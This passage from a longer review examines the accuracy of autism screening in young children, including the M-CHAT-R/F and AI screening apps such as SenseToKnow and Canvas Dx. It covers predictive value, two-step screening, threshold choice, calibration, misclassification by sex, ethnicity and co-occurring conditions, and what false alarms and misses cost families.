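The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, there is one autistic child for every 30 others. A flag multiplies these odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.870 ÷ 0.159, or about 5.5. The odds become 5.5 to 30, which is a 15% chance that a flagged child is autistic. In the clinic, the odds start at 1 to 1 and become 5.5 to 1, or 85%.

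For half the flagged children in the ordinary population to be autistic, the program could wrongly flag no more than 281 of the 9,677 non-autistic children, which requires a specificity of about 97%. Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the program caught all 323 autistic children but its specificity were still 84.1%, about 17% of the children it flagged would be autistic.

*Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) describes an Australian programme of repeated developmental checks, SACS-R, that reached a specificity of 99.6%. Of the children it flagged, 82.6% were autistic (its positive predictive value). It caught only 61.5% of the autistic children, though that share rose when a further check at 42 months was included.

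The share of flagged children who are autistic also depends on the local autism rate. At the lowest and highest rates in CDC's *Autism Prevalence Varies Across US Communities*, 5% of the children flagged by the program above would be autistic in Laredo, Texas, and 23% in California. Some of that range reflects how well each community identifies autistic children, so the true difference is probably smaller. At the separate rates for boys and girls in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, 22% of the flagged boys and 7% of the flagged girls would be autistic.

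All of these figures are illustrations, because they assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, when both vary. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* reports that the M-CHAT had a specificity of 87% and a sensitivity of 69% among children born extremely early. Among those born small for their gestational age, the specificity was 95% and the sensitivity was 53%, though the sensitivity figure is very uncertain. To find the test's predictive value among its own patients, a clinic has to count how many of the children it flags turn out to be autistic.

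The predictive value a developer reports also depends on who took part in the test. ASDetect, an app for parents, reached 84% in pilot data, but 71% of the parents already had concerns about their child's development. Kurmashev and Karaieva also list a "false-positive rate" of 16% for the app. This is probably the share of flagged children who were not autistic, since 84% and 16% add up to 100%. The term usually means the share of non-autistic children who are flagged, which can be much lower.

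### The M-CHAT-R/F in research studies

The M-CHAT-R/F has 20 yes-or-no questions for parents of toddlers aged 16 to 30 months. A score of 0 to 2 needs no further action unless there are other reasons for concern. A score of 3 to 7 leads to a follow-up interview with the parent about the worrying answers, and the child still screens positive if at least two of those answers remain a concern. A child who scores 8 or more goes straight to an assessment.

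*Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* (2014) tested these steps on 16,071 toddlers at routine check-ups. Of the children who still screened positive at the end, 47.5% were autistic. Most of the others also had difficulties. According to The Hospitalist's *Revised autism screening tool more accurate*, 36% of the flagged children had another developmental delay, 11% had developmental concerns without a diagnosis, and 5% were developing typically. Diana Robins, who led the study, and two colleagues co-own the company that licenses the questionnaire for electronic products.

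Later studies found similar results. *Meta-analysis of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers* (Aishworiya, Ma and colleagues, 2023) pooled 18 samples with 49,841 children. The positive predictive value for autism was 51.2% in ordinary community samples and 75.6% in high-risk ones, such as younger siblings of autistic children. For any developmental disorder, it was 89.0%.

Their specificity is much harder to interpret. It is 45.7% counting only the children who were assessed, and 97.1% counting everyone who passed the screen as not autistic. Researchers had assessed only 780 of the children who passed, fewer than 2%. For example, suppose that 50 flagged children turn out not to be autistic, and that 5,000 other children pass the screen, of whom researchers assess 40 and find none autistic. The specificity is 40 out of 90, or 44%, by the first method and 5,000 out of 5,050, or 99%,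 by the second.

Aishworiya and colleagues prefer the lower figure because nobody knows whether the unassessed children are autistic. But the higher figure must be much closer to the truth for specificity, because nearly all of the many thousands of children who passed would be correct negatives even if a few hundred were autistic. The preference makes more sense for sensitivity, which looks higher than it is when autistic children who passed are never assessed.

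When autism is uncommon, a small difference in a test's specificity greatly changes the share of flagged children who are autistic. Wieckowski, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers*, pooled 50 studies of the original and revised versions and found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%. *Screening and diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder* pooled six studies of the M-CHAT-R/F and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 98%. In a population where one in 31 children is autistic, 32% of flagged children would be autistic under the first pair of figures and 57% under the second.

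In the second analysis, a flagged child has a 42% chance of being autistic when the prevalence is 2%. This estimate is very imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of autism runs from 6 to 205, so the chance could be anywhere from 11% to 81%.

### The M-CHAT in routine care

In ordinary clinics the results are much worse. Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues followed 25,999 children in the Philadelphia area until they were four to eight years old (*Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network*). *Primary Care Autism Screening and Later Autism Diagnosis* (2020) did much the same with the records of 36,233 toddlers in Utah. Both studies used older versions of the questionnaire, but the Philadelphia researchers considered the older and newer versions about equally accurate. The specificities in the table come from *Early Prediction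 of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data*.

| | Philadelphia | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Later diagnosed as autistic | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Specificity | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 14.6% | 17.8% |

Most of the autistic children had passed the screen. Based on these figures, a toddler in Philadelphia who passed had a 98.6% chance of not being autistic, only slightly higher than the 97.8% chance for a toddler who had never been screened.

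Wallis and Guthrie, in *Identifying Autism Spectrum Disorder in Real-World Health Care Settings*, note that the earlier studies had research assistants, strict procedures and quick, free assessments. Researchers in the routine-care studies also looked harder for missed children, by checking the records years later. In their meta-analysis of 50 studies, Wieckowski and colleagues likewise found that accuracy was higher when researchers confirmed cases around the time of the screen than when they followed the children over time. The Transmitter's *Journal Club* discussed the meta-analysis under a headline saying that it "oversells" the questionnaire.

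Following children for years isn't a perfect test either. Some of the autistic children may have shown few signs at 18 months, and Kurmashev and Karaieva note that a child who passed the screen may still have come to a doctor's attention in another way. Flagged children who were never assessed may also have been recorded as not autistic, which would lower the positive predictive value. Even so, a doctor who receives a result in an ordinary clinic should expect figures closer to those from routine care than to those from research.

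### What the follow-up interview does

The interview removes most of the false alarms. The clearest figures come from *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), a study of 11,190 toddlers in Shanghai. The questionnaire alone flagged 459 children, of whom 33 (7%) were autistic. After the interviews, 105 were still positive, including all 33 autistic children. The positive predictive value rose to 31%, and false alarms fell from 426 to 72.

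Even the 31% may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues counted 22 of the 105 children as not autistic after their families refused an assessment. Among the 83 children whom specialists assessed, 40% were autistic.

How many children the interview clears varies between studies:

| Study | Interviewed | Still positive |
|---|---|---|
| Greek validation | 73 | 15 (21%) |
| Robins, earlier version | 362 | 61 (17%) |
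| Shanghai | 413 | 59 (14%) |
| Philadelphia, routine care | 1,660 | 100 (6%) |

The Greek figures are from *Validation of the Updated (March 2025) Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers*, and the second row is from Robins (2008), *Screening for autism spectrum disorders in primary care settings*. In the 2014 validation study, about a third of the interviewed children still screened positive after the interview. The much lower share in Philadelphia could mean that busy doctors cleared some children whom a researcher would still have flagged, but confirming this would require the children's later diagnoses.

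Doctors often skip the interview, and did so routinely according to the Utah study. Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) found in *Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers* that only 41.8% of the 3,969 children in the Philadelphia network who should have had an interview got one. Of the 2,882 children who left the check-up with a positive result, 2,309 had a middling score and no interview. If interviews had cleared 94% of those 2,309 too, only about 710 children would have remained positive.

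Skipping the interview therefore probably explains much of the low positive predictive value in routine care. It can't explain the low sensitivity, because the interview only removes flags.

### Two tests in a row

The interview is an example of two-step screening, in which a cheap test picks out children for a more careful one. In theory, the second test can greatly increase the share of flags that are right. Suppose a second program with the same accuracy tests the 1,820 children whom the first one flagged in the ordinary population. It flags 87.0% of the 281 autistic children, or 244, and 15.9% of the 1,539 others, or 245. About half of the remaining flags are right, compared with 15% after one test. However, the two programs together miss 79 autistic children, while the first program alone misses 42.

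This calculation assumes that the two programs make mistakes independently, so that a non-autistic child flagged by the first is no more likely than other non-autistic children to be flagged by the second. That is rarely true. A child who can't hear well may appear not to respond to his name on a questionnaire, in a video and in front of a doctor. If the second program wrongly flagged half of the 1,539 children instead of 15.9%, only 24% of the children still flagged would be autistic. If it flagged all of them, the second test would make the results worse, because it would remove only autistic children.

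This effect was strong in the Shanghai data. Doctors there also gave each toddler a short observation test. They called the child's name twice and, if the child didn't look, asked for two simple actions such as waving goodbye. Of the toddlers counted as not autistic, 426 failed the questionnaire and 45 failed the observation test. If the errors were independent, about two children should have failed both, but 33 did.

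As many as 14 of those 33 may never have had an assessment, so at least 19 did. If the two tests' errors were independent, more than 90% of the children who failed both would have been autistic. The actual figure was 42%, only slightly higher than the 38% for the observation test alone.

Two AI tools can make the same errors, especially if both use the same parent's answers or learned from the same labels. Multiplying their published accuracies is then misleading. Researchers need to test the second tool on children whom the first has flagged.

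A clinic can instead refer a child who fails either of two tests. This catches more autistic children but adds false alarms. In Shanghai, referring toddlers who failed the observation test, in addition to those still positive after the interview, led to 21 more referrals and found three more autistic children. Repeating a questionnaire at a later visit has a similar effect. In Philadelphia, this raised sensitivity from 38.8% to 49.6% and lowered specificity from 94.9% to 93.7%.

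### Choosing the threshold

Researchers often set a program's threshold to reach a particular specificity. *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* did this to compare its prediction model with the M-CHAT questionnaire. At the same specificity, the model's sensitivity was equal or higher. Matching specificity is a fair way to compare two tools, but it doesn't establish which specificity a clinic should aim for.

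The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Call the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, both measured against the right decision, and suppose a child has a probability p of being autistic. If the clinic flags her, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Flagging is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

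The harm that a false alarm or a miss does to a family is hard to measure, but every threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. If a clinic refers all 1,820 flagged children in the first example instead of none, it accepts 1,539 false alarms to find 281 autistic children. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

Suppose a clinic decides that a miss is nine times as bad. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The Shanghai counts give a rough probability for each result:

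| Questionnaire result | Children | Autistic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 3 to 7, before the interview | 413 | 13 | 3% |
| Score 3 to 7, still positive afterwards | 59 | 13 | 22% |
| Score 8 or more | 46 | 20 | 43% |

A toddler who scores 5 has a 3% chance of being autistic. If missing an autistic child counts as 9 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral, the expected harm is 0.97 for referring him at once and 0.27 (0.03 × 9) for not referring him, so the doctor should do the interview first. If he is still positive after the interview, his chance is 22%. The expected harm is then 0.78 for referring him and 1.98 for not referring him, so he should get an assessment. A toddler who scores 8 is well above the threshold from the start. With this weighting, the rule leads to the same steps as the official instructions.

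The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the children given a p of 10% are autistic. Many classifiers are trained on groups in which half the children are autistic. Suppose one of these classifiers is well calibrated for its training group and gives a girl a score of 0.70, which corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 in that group. In a population with one autistic child for every 30 others, her odds are 30 times lower, so her chance of being autistic is about 7%. A doctor who put 0.70 into the rule would refer her, although her chance is below the clinic's threshold of 10%.

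This correction is enough only if the autistic children in both groups are alike, and so are the non-autistic children. Otherwise the clinic has to check the scores against diagnoses of its own patients. If 14 of 200 children who score around 0.70 turn out to be autistic, a child with that score at that clinic has roughly a 7% chance of being autistic. Even with 200 children, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, so the clinic couldn't be sure whether it was above or below the threshold.

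Membership degrees aren't probabilities, and neither are the scores that hand-written rules calculate from them, so neither can go into the rule. When the designer of the fuzzy system in the worked example changed where "low" ends, the boy's score fell from 0.70 to 0.50 but his chance of being autistic stayed the same, so at least one of the two numbers can't be that chance. A clinic could use such a score by counting how many children with similar scores are autistic, but it would have to count again every time someone changed the definition of "low".

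## Which children are most often misjudged?

Screening programs tend to wrongly flag children who have another developmental condition, such as ADHD, and to miss autistic children whose traits are less obvious. It is harder to say whether they also do worse for girls or particular ethnic groups, because most studies include too few of these children. Doctors have probably also overlooked some autistic children in these groups, which makes the diagnoses used to check the programs unreliable.

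### Why classifiers confuse autism with other conditions

Many autism classifiers are trained only on autistic and typically developing children. They can use any trait that separates those two groups, even one that has little to do with autism in particular. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the autistic children in the training data started talking late, compared with 10% of the others. The program learns that late talking multiplies the odds of autism by six. In a speech clinic where every child talks late, late talking doesn't help identify the autistic children, but the program still multiplies each child's odds by six. It has learned to detect atypical development in general, because all the atypically developing children in its training data were autistic.

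Testing on the same two groups hides the problem and makes a program seem more accurate than it is. Arslan and Gül (2026) call this spectrum bias in *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)*. For example, the program in the Chinese study of video and speech was much less accurate when the comparison group was children with other developmental disorders.

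*Challenges in the Differential Classification of Individual Diagnoses from Co-Occurring Autism* (Jaiswal, Wall and Washington, 2024) found a similar drop in a US survey with usable records for 270,978 children. The labels came from parents, who reported whether a doctor had ever told them their child had autism or ADHD. A logistic regression recognised children with either diagnosis with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 95%. When it had to classify children as having autism, ADHD, both or neither, sensitivity fell to 67% and specificity to 66%. It often confused autism with ADHD and gave the two similar probabilities.

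Some of these figures are doubtful. The four-way results for all the questions are identical to those for a smaller set, which looks like a copying error. The 92% also depends on a program that filled in missing answers. But using only another set of questions, sensitivity was 87% for either diagnosis and 66% for the four-way choice, so the drop is probably real.

### ADHD

A program can learn to tell autism from ADHD if its training data include both. In *Use of machine learning for behavioral distinction of autism and ADHD*, Duda, Ma and colleagues (2016) reached an AUC of 0.965 with five questions from a 65-item form, although their data covered 2,775 people with autism and only 150 with ADHD. *Multiclass classification of Autism Spectrum Disorder, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* reports that a follow-up with new survey data had an AUC of 0.89.

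Many children have both autism and ADHD. In the survey that Jaiswal and colleagues used, 47% of the autistic children also had an ADHD diagnosis. *A data driven machine learning approach to differentiate between autism spectrum disorder* reports that five items from the ADOS and ADI-R reliably separated autistic people, with or without ADHD, from others referred to the same specialist clinics. But collecting those items requires a trained examiner and a long interview with a parent.

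Catherine Lord, who created the ADOS, and her co-author Wilson had raised the concern that tools like SenseToKnow, a tablet app from Duke University, might detect developmental differences in general rather than autism specifically. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues, August 2026) partly answers that concern. In the study, 183 children aged 3 to 8 used the app. The table shows group averages.

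| | Neurotypical | ADHD | Autism | Autism and ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 41 | 48 | 53 | 41 |
| Correlation between gaze and who is speaking | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Time facing the screen, films of people | 94% | 94% | 82% | 87% |
| Complexity of head movements, films of people | 24.5 | 24.8 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| Developmental quotient | 116 | 108 | 83 | 89 |

On average, ADHD didn't hide the signs of autism that the app measures. After adjustment for age, autism was associated with 21 of the app's 23 measurements and ADHD with none. No measurement separated the autistic children with ADHD from those without it. The children with ADHD alone differed from the neurotypical children mainly during films without people, when they moved their heads more and faced the screen less.

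These averages don't show how often the app would misjudge a child. If the gaze correlation follows a bell curve in each group, its AUC for distinguishing children with both conditions from children with ADHD alone would be only about 0.67. Combining all 23 measurements could work better, but Aikat and colleagues did not test this and write that their study was not designed for classifying individuals. A Princeton Engineering article acknowledges the same limit, although its headline says that the tool "distinguishes autism from ADHD".

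The autistic groups also had much lower developmental quotients, which measure general development. The researchers did not adjust for this, so some of the differences may reflect general ability. Results from a comparison group with an average quotient of 108 can't show how the app would assess a child who has ADHD and a marked delay.

Autism questionnaires have produced both false alarms and misses in people with ADHD. *Clinical correlates of errors in machine-learning diagnostic model of autism spectrum disorder* (2025), a study from Taiwan, trained classifiers on answers about autistic traits and examined whom they misjudged. The non-autistic people they wrongly flagged had more behavioural problems and more often had ADHD. In *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population*, the M-CHAT flagged only 30% of the 30 autistic children who also had ADHD, compared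 with about 65% of the much larger group with childhood autism. The 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from 14% to 48%, so the sensitivity was low, though the exact figure is uncertain.

### Language delay, intellectual disability, hearing loss and anxiety

*Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the main SenseToKnow trial, the program wrongly classified as autistic 25 of the 98 non-autistic toddlers who had a developmental or language delay. That is about one in four, compared with one in five neurotypical toddlers in the main analysis. The program also distinguished autistic toddlers from those with a delay less well than from neurotypical toddlers, with an AUC of 0.83 instead of 0.90.

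This is better than one would expect from a program that recognised only delay. The same measurements were poor at telling delayed toddlers from neurotypical ones, with an AUC of 0.65. However, the autistic toddlers had weaker language than the delayed group, which Perochon and colleagues say may have made them easier to recognise.

Intellectual disability can make autism easier to detect and also cause false alarms. In the study of high-risk newborns, the M-CHAT flagged 71% of the 42 autistic children who had an intellectual disability. It also flagged 34% of the 113 children already diagnosed with a neurosensory or cognitive disability, compared with 11% of the other 2,065. Some of the flagged children were autistic, so the 34% is not a false-alarm rate.

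Few figures show how often hearing loss causes false alarms, because researchers often exclude deaf children, as in the primary care study of Canvas Dx. Aikat and colleagues also excluded children whose sensory impairments would interfere with the test.

Megerian and colleagues report that Canvas Dx gave an indeterminate result for about three in four children with an anxiety disorder (26 of 35) and about three in four with ADHD (79 of 106). Of the other nine children with anxiety, two got a positive result and seven a negative one. These counts include autistic children, so they don't show how many of the results were wrong.

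Karen Pierce, a neuroscientist who is developing an eye-tracking test, says in The Transmitter's *New tablet-based tools to spot autism draw excitement — and questions* that researchers should test the tablet-based tools on toddlers with a wide range of developmental conditions. This would reveal the errors, but to correct them, the makers would also have to include such children in the training data.

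### Less obvious autism, and older children

Canvas Dx was much better at recognising autistic children with pronounced traits than those with less pronounced ones. In its main trial, specialists rated how much support 121 of the 122 autistic children needed.

| Support needed | Autistic children | Positive | Indeterminate | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very substantial | 65 | 44 (68%) | 21 | 0 |
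| Substantial | 51 | 18 (35%) | 32 | 1 |
| Some | 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 | 0 |

The trial had only five autistic children in the mildest category, so its high overall sensitivity is weak evidence about children like them.

The Taiwanese study shows what can happen when a classifier is trained on too few autistic people. One model was trained on a community sample of 3,297 non-autistic people and only 35 autistic people. It identified at least 91% of the autistic people in that sample but only 65% of 1,203 autistic people from clinics, missing about 420. Models trained on the clinic sample missed only 5 to 9% of autistic people there. The autistic people the community model missed tended to have higher IQs and fewer social and attention problems. Such a model might miss a quiet girl who talks fluently and does well at school.

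The evidence on age is mixed. Canvas Dx gave an indeterminate result to 74% of children aged three and over, compared with 61% of younger children. Among non-autistic children who got a definite result, it was correct more often for the older group (36 of 41) than for the younger group (20 of 30). It also correctly identified all 22 older autistic children who got a definite result.

Signs of autism can also change with age. Autistic toddlers usually respond to their names less often than other toddlers. But in the regression by Aikat and colleagues, autistic children aged 3 to 8 responded more often than other children, by 16 percentage points. Unless the table has the wrong plus or minus sign, a program that learned from toddlers to treat fewer responses as a sign of autism would apply that rule in the wrong direction to older children.

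### Girls and boys

SenseToKnow flagged 33 of 38 autistic boys (87%) and 10 of 11 autistic girls (91%). The result for girls is encouraging, but with only 11 autistic girls, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. The reported specificity was 78% for boys and 84% for girls, but these figures may be swapped, because one table in the paper lists 170 neurotypical boys and 158 neurotypical girls while another has the numbers reversed.

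A positive result from Canvas Dx was correct for 51 of 58 boys (88%) but only 12 of 20 girls (60%). If positive results were equally reliable for both sexes, a gap at least this unusual would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Megerian and colleagues say they detected no difference in performance by sex, because the confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

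Most of the gap is probably because a smaller share of the girls were autistic. If the program had been as sensitive and specific for girls as for boys, about 69% of the girls' positive results would have been correct. The rest of the difference could be chance. The practical point for parents is still that two in five of the girls' positive results were wrong.

In the study of high-risk newborns, the M-CHAT's sensitivity was 64% for boys and 56% for girls. The confidence interval for girls runs from 35% to 74%, so these figures don't establish a difference between the sexes either.

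Larger studies could settle the question. Researchers would need about 140 autistic girls to measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points. In the SenseToKnow trial, 11 of 206 girls were autistic, so at that rate they would have to recruit about 2,600 girls.

### Ethnic groups

The largest measured gap is in SenseToKnow's false alarms. The Canvas Dx rows in this table include only children with a definite result, and some children appear in more than one row.

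| Tool and group | Autistic children flagged | Non-autistic children not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow, white | 19 of 23 (83%) | 211 of 255 (83%) |
| SenseToKnow, Black | 10 of 11 (91%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| SenseToKnow, other races | 14 of 15 (93%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| SenseToKnow, Hispanic | 12 of 13 (92%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Canvas Dx, white | 27 of 28 (96%) | 37 of 47 (79%) |
| Canvas Dx, Black | 19 of 19 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
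| Canvas Dx, Hispanic | 14 of 14 (100%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

SenseToKnow wrongly flagged 46% of the neurotypical Black toddlers and 17% of the neurotypical white toddlers. The study included only 28 neurotypical Black toddlers, so the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 30% to 64%, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Perochon and colleagues calculate that if 2% of toddlers were autistic, 9% of the white toddlers the app flagged would be autistic, compared with 4% of the Black toddlers it flagged.

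The SenseToKnow researchers report the lower specificity and call for larger studies, but their abstract mentions only that sensitivity was similar across groups. Arslan and Gül then describe SenseToKnow's accuracy as stable across sex, race and ethnicity. They also list Canvas Dx as having no results by sex, although Megerian and colleagues published them. Still, they seem right that few of the 16 tools they reviewed had published accuracy by group.

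The cause of the gap is unknown. The camera software may measure some faces less accurately. Some of the 13 Black toddlers may also have had undiagnosed autism, because the trial did not give every toddler a full assessment. Canvas Dx had no such gap, but eight Black children are too few to show that it is equally specific for them.

### Translations and other languages

The Canvas Dx trial excluded families who didn't speak English, so it provides no error rate for them. The SenseToKnow trial offered English and Spanish versions, but its good results for Hispanic toddlers don't show how well the Spanish version works, because many Hispanic families speak English.

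Translated questionnaires can work reasonably well. *Malay translation and validation of modified checklist for autism in toddlers* reports that the Malay M-CHAT-R/F flagged 67 of 90 autistic children (74%) and 14 of 154 others (9%). The study had no comparable group of English-speaking families, so it can't show whether the translation made the questionnaire less accurate.

A screening program may still misjudge children after its words are translated. *Artificial intelligence, autism care, and health equity* warns that a program built on one population may misinterpret eye contact or facial expressions that are normal in another. Speech classifiers have also done badly in languages they weren't trained on.

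### Bias in past diagnoses

All these error rates depend on the clinicians' diagnoses used as the reference. If clinicians overlook more autistic children in one group, a program can match their diagnoses equally well in every group and still miss more autistic children in that one. In this invented example, the program flags 90% of the autistic children clinicians diagnosed and none of the autistic children they overlooked.

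| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed by clinicians | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged by the program | 81 | 54 |
| Sensitivity measured against the diagnoses | 90% | 90% |
| Actual sensitivity | 81% | 54% |

Researchers who judged the program by these diagnoses would conclude that it worked equally well for both sexes. If a better program also flagged 20 of the 40 undiagnosed girls, the researchers would count those girls as false alarms, and the better program would appear less specific. If its makers then retrained it on the same diagnoses, it would learn to stop flagging such girls.

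Real labels probably have this problem. Black and Hispanic children in the United States are diagnosed with autism later than white children, according to *Promises, Pitfalls, and Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatrics*. Daniel Geschwind, an autism researcher in Los Angeles, told National Geographic that their parents notice the signs about as early as other parents, but that these children need more appointments and are more likely to get an inaccurate diagnosis. The SenseToKnow researchers checked medical records only up to the age of four, so they could have counted a girl diagnosed at 14, the average age for girls in the Norwegian cohort, as neurotypical.

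Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that some children in their survey probably had undiagnosed autism. Their program uses sex as an input, and since 4.5% of boys and 1.3% of girls in the survey had an autism diagnosis, a girl would presumably get a lower score than a boy with identical answers. The lower score is reasonable to the extent that autism really is rarer in girls, but the program also repeats any tendency of doctors to overlook autistic girls.

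*Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, 2026) aimed to evaluate fairness as well as accuracy, using assessments of 639 toddlers, about 30% of them girls. Such checks are useful, but they can't reveal a bias that the program shares with the reference diagnoses. To find that, researchers would have to carefully assess children whom neither the program nor their doctors had flagged, including enough girls and children from minority groups to compare. The Canvas Dx trial did part of this, because specialists assessed every child in the analysis. But children could enter the trial only if a parent or doctor was already worried, so it couldn't find autistic children whom everyone had overlooked.

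## What does a wrong result do to a child and family?

A false alarm can put a family through months of worry and several appointments, and it takes up an assessment slot that another child needed. A missed case can delay support, though it is uncertain how much a child loses from the delay. A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than either, because it is hard to undo.

Almost all the evidence on these harms comes from studies of ordinary screening questionnaires. The main trials of Canvas Dx, EarliPoint and SenseToKnow measured how often the tools were wrong, but not how wrong results affected families. Later studies of Canvas Dx added some figures on waiting times and how easy parents found the app. The worry, expense, unneeded therapy and lost time that might follow a wrong automated result are inferred from ordinary screening.

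### After a false alarm

Families often wait a long time to learn that a screening result was wrong. *Referral patterns and outcomes of children who failed Modified Checklist for Autism* followed 82 children in Penang, Malaysia, who had failed the M-CHAT. The median wait was nearly 11 months for a first specialist review and about 13 months for a final diagnosis, since the specialists needed more than one visit. Most of the children were screened at 18 months, so a typical child was over two and a half when the family got an answer. These figures include both autistic and non-autistic children.

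Seven other families in Penang refused further assessment, as did 22 of the 105 families with a positive result in the Shanghai study. Nobody has confirmed or corrected their children's positive results. *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016), a statement by the US Preventive Services Task Force, notes that many families drop out of even good studies. The Task Force, an independent panel that evaluates preventive care, takes this as a sign that the process may be difficult for some families.

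Parents have reported confusion, stress and anxiety during screening and assessment. It is hard to say how much of this false alarms cause, because parents of autistic children go through the same process and some parents were already worried before the screening. There is some evidence from screening during pregnancy. *Psychological Impact of False-Positive Results in Obstetric Screening*, a systematic review, found that false positives caused immediate distress that later passed. The review recommends prompt confirmatory testing, which the families in Penang didn't get, so their worry may have lasted much longer.

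Some parents may also pay for therapy before anyone has assessed the child. The task force doesn't think behavioural therapy usually does significant harm, but some programmes take up to 40 hours a week. The Transmitter's *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism* reports that the M-CHAT had a higher false-positive rate among non-white and low-income families than among white, high-income ones. Low-income families are therefore more likely to spend money and time on therapy their child doesn't need.

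A false alarm can also delay the discovery of the real problem. A toddler who doesn't answer to her name because she can't hear well might wait 11 months for an autism specialist before anyone tests her hearing. Her doctor can avoid most of this delay by arranging a hearing test at the same time as the referral.

Other children wait longer too. Suppose a clinic receives 100 referrals a month and can assess all of them. A new screening program adds 20 referrals a month, three of them for autistic children. After a year, the queue is 240 children longer, and a newly referred child waits an extra 2.4 months. The program has led to referrals for 36 more autistic children, but it has also delayed assessment for those whom parents or doctors would have referred anyway.

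### Flagged children who have other needs

Supporters of screening reply that few of these children are developing typically. UC Davis Health (2023), reporting on an analysis of more than a dozen M-CHAT-R/F studies, says that most of the flagged children who turned out not to be autistic had other developmental challenges. In the 2014 validation study, only about 5% of all flagged toddlers were developing typically. A boy with a language delay, for example, may get speech therapy sooner because he was wrongly flagged for autism.

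This benefits the boy if the therapy helps and he wouldn't soon have got it anyway. The task force considered this argument and concluded that nobody knew whether finding these other problems early improves children's health.

The share of wrongly flagged children who have another problem also differs between AI tools. All 15 children whom Canvas Dx wrongly flagged in its main trial had another condition. SenseToKnow wrongly flagged 25 toddlers with a developmental or language delay and 63 neurotypical toddlers, so about seven in ten of the toddlers it wrongly flagged had no known delay. The difference is partly due to who took part in each trial, but a clinic that used an app at every check-up couldn't assume that its false alarms would usually uncover another problem.

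### After a miss

Most parents whose child passes a screen are right to feel reassured. In a Norwegian study summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 68,197 children passed the M-CHAT at 18 months, and 228 of them (about one in 300) later received an autism diagnosis. *Screening may miss signs of autism, especially in girls* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that the checklist had missed subtle signs in some of these children and that such misses delay diagnosis.

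The delay is plausible, but the Norwegian study is weak evidence for it. Parents filled in the checklist for research, not at a check-up, so the study can't show how often a doctor or parent stopped looking for autism because of a negative result. To measure any delay, researchers would have to compare autistic children whom the screening missed with similar autistic children who were never screened, and see which group was diagnosed sooner.

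False reassurance does the most harm when a parent later becomes worried. If a father notices that his two-and-a-half-year-old son has stopped using words, a negative result from a year earlier is a bad reason to delay follow-up. The task force advises doctors to listen carefully to parents' concerns and follow them up promptly with a validated tool.

### How much does earlier support help?

The harm of missing an autistic child depends mostly on what the child would have gained from earlier support. The task force found 26 randomised trials of early intensive behavioural and developmental programmes for young autistic children. Four tested programmes delivered by trained clinicians and reported effects on cognition and language. In three of these, including the largest (294 children), cognitive scores improved by 11 to 16 points more than in the comparison groups, a large effect of roughly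 one standard deviation. The fourth found no difference, but it compared two ways of delivering the same programme, so it is little evidence against the treatment.

Results were weaker for other types of programme. In twelve trials, play-based or interaction-based programmes improved some measures of interaction but not others. Trials of programmes delivered by parents had inconsistent or negative results. Most of the trials had only 20 to 40 children.

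The children in these trials had also come to specialists because someone had noticed a problem, and many had marked difficulties. A screening test finds younger children, often with milder traits, and they may benefit less.

A missed child usually still gets support, but later, so measuring the harm of a miss means comparing children who start at two with children who start at three or four. These trials compare treatment with less treatment, which can show that the treatment works but not how much a delay matters. The cohort of 131 children described earlier comes closest to this comparison of starting ages, but it wasn't a randomised trial.

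The task force therefore gave autism screening an "I", for insufficient evidence, which is not a recommendation against screening. The rating applies to children aged 18 to 30 months whose parents and doctors have no concerns. Evidence of benefit was missing because no trial had compared screened children with unscreened ones. The task force rated the harms of screening and behavioural treatment as "no greater than small", although The Transmitter described the risk of false positives as a reason for the decision.

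The judgement about harm may now be too optimistic. It relied partly on studies in which about half of the flagged toddlers were autistic. In studies of routine care published since then, about one in six were, so there were roughly five false alarms, rather than one, for every autistic child found.

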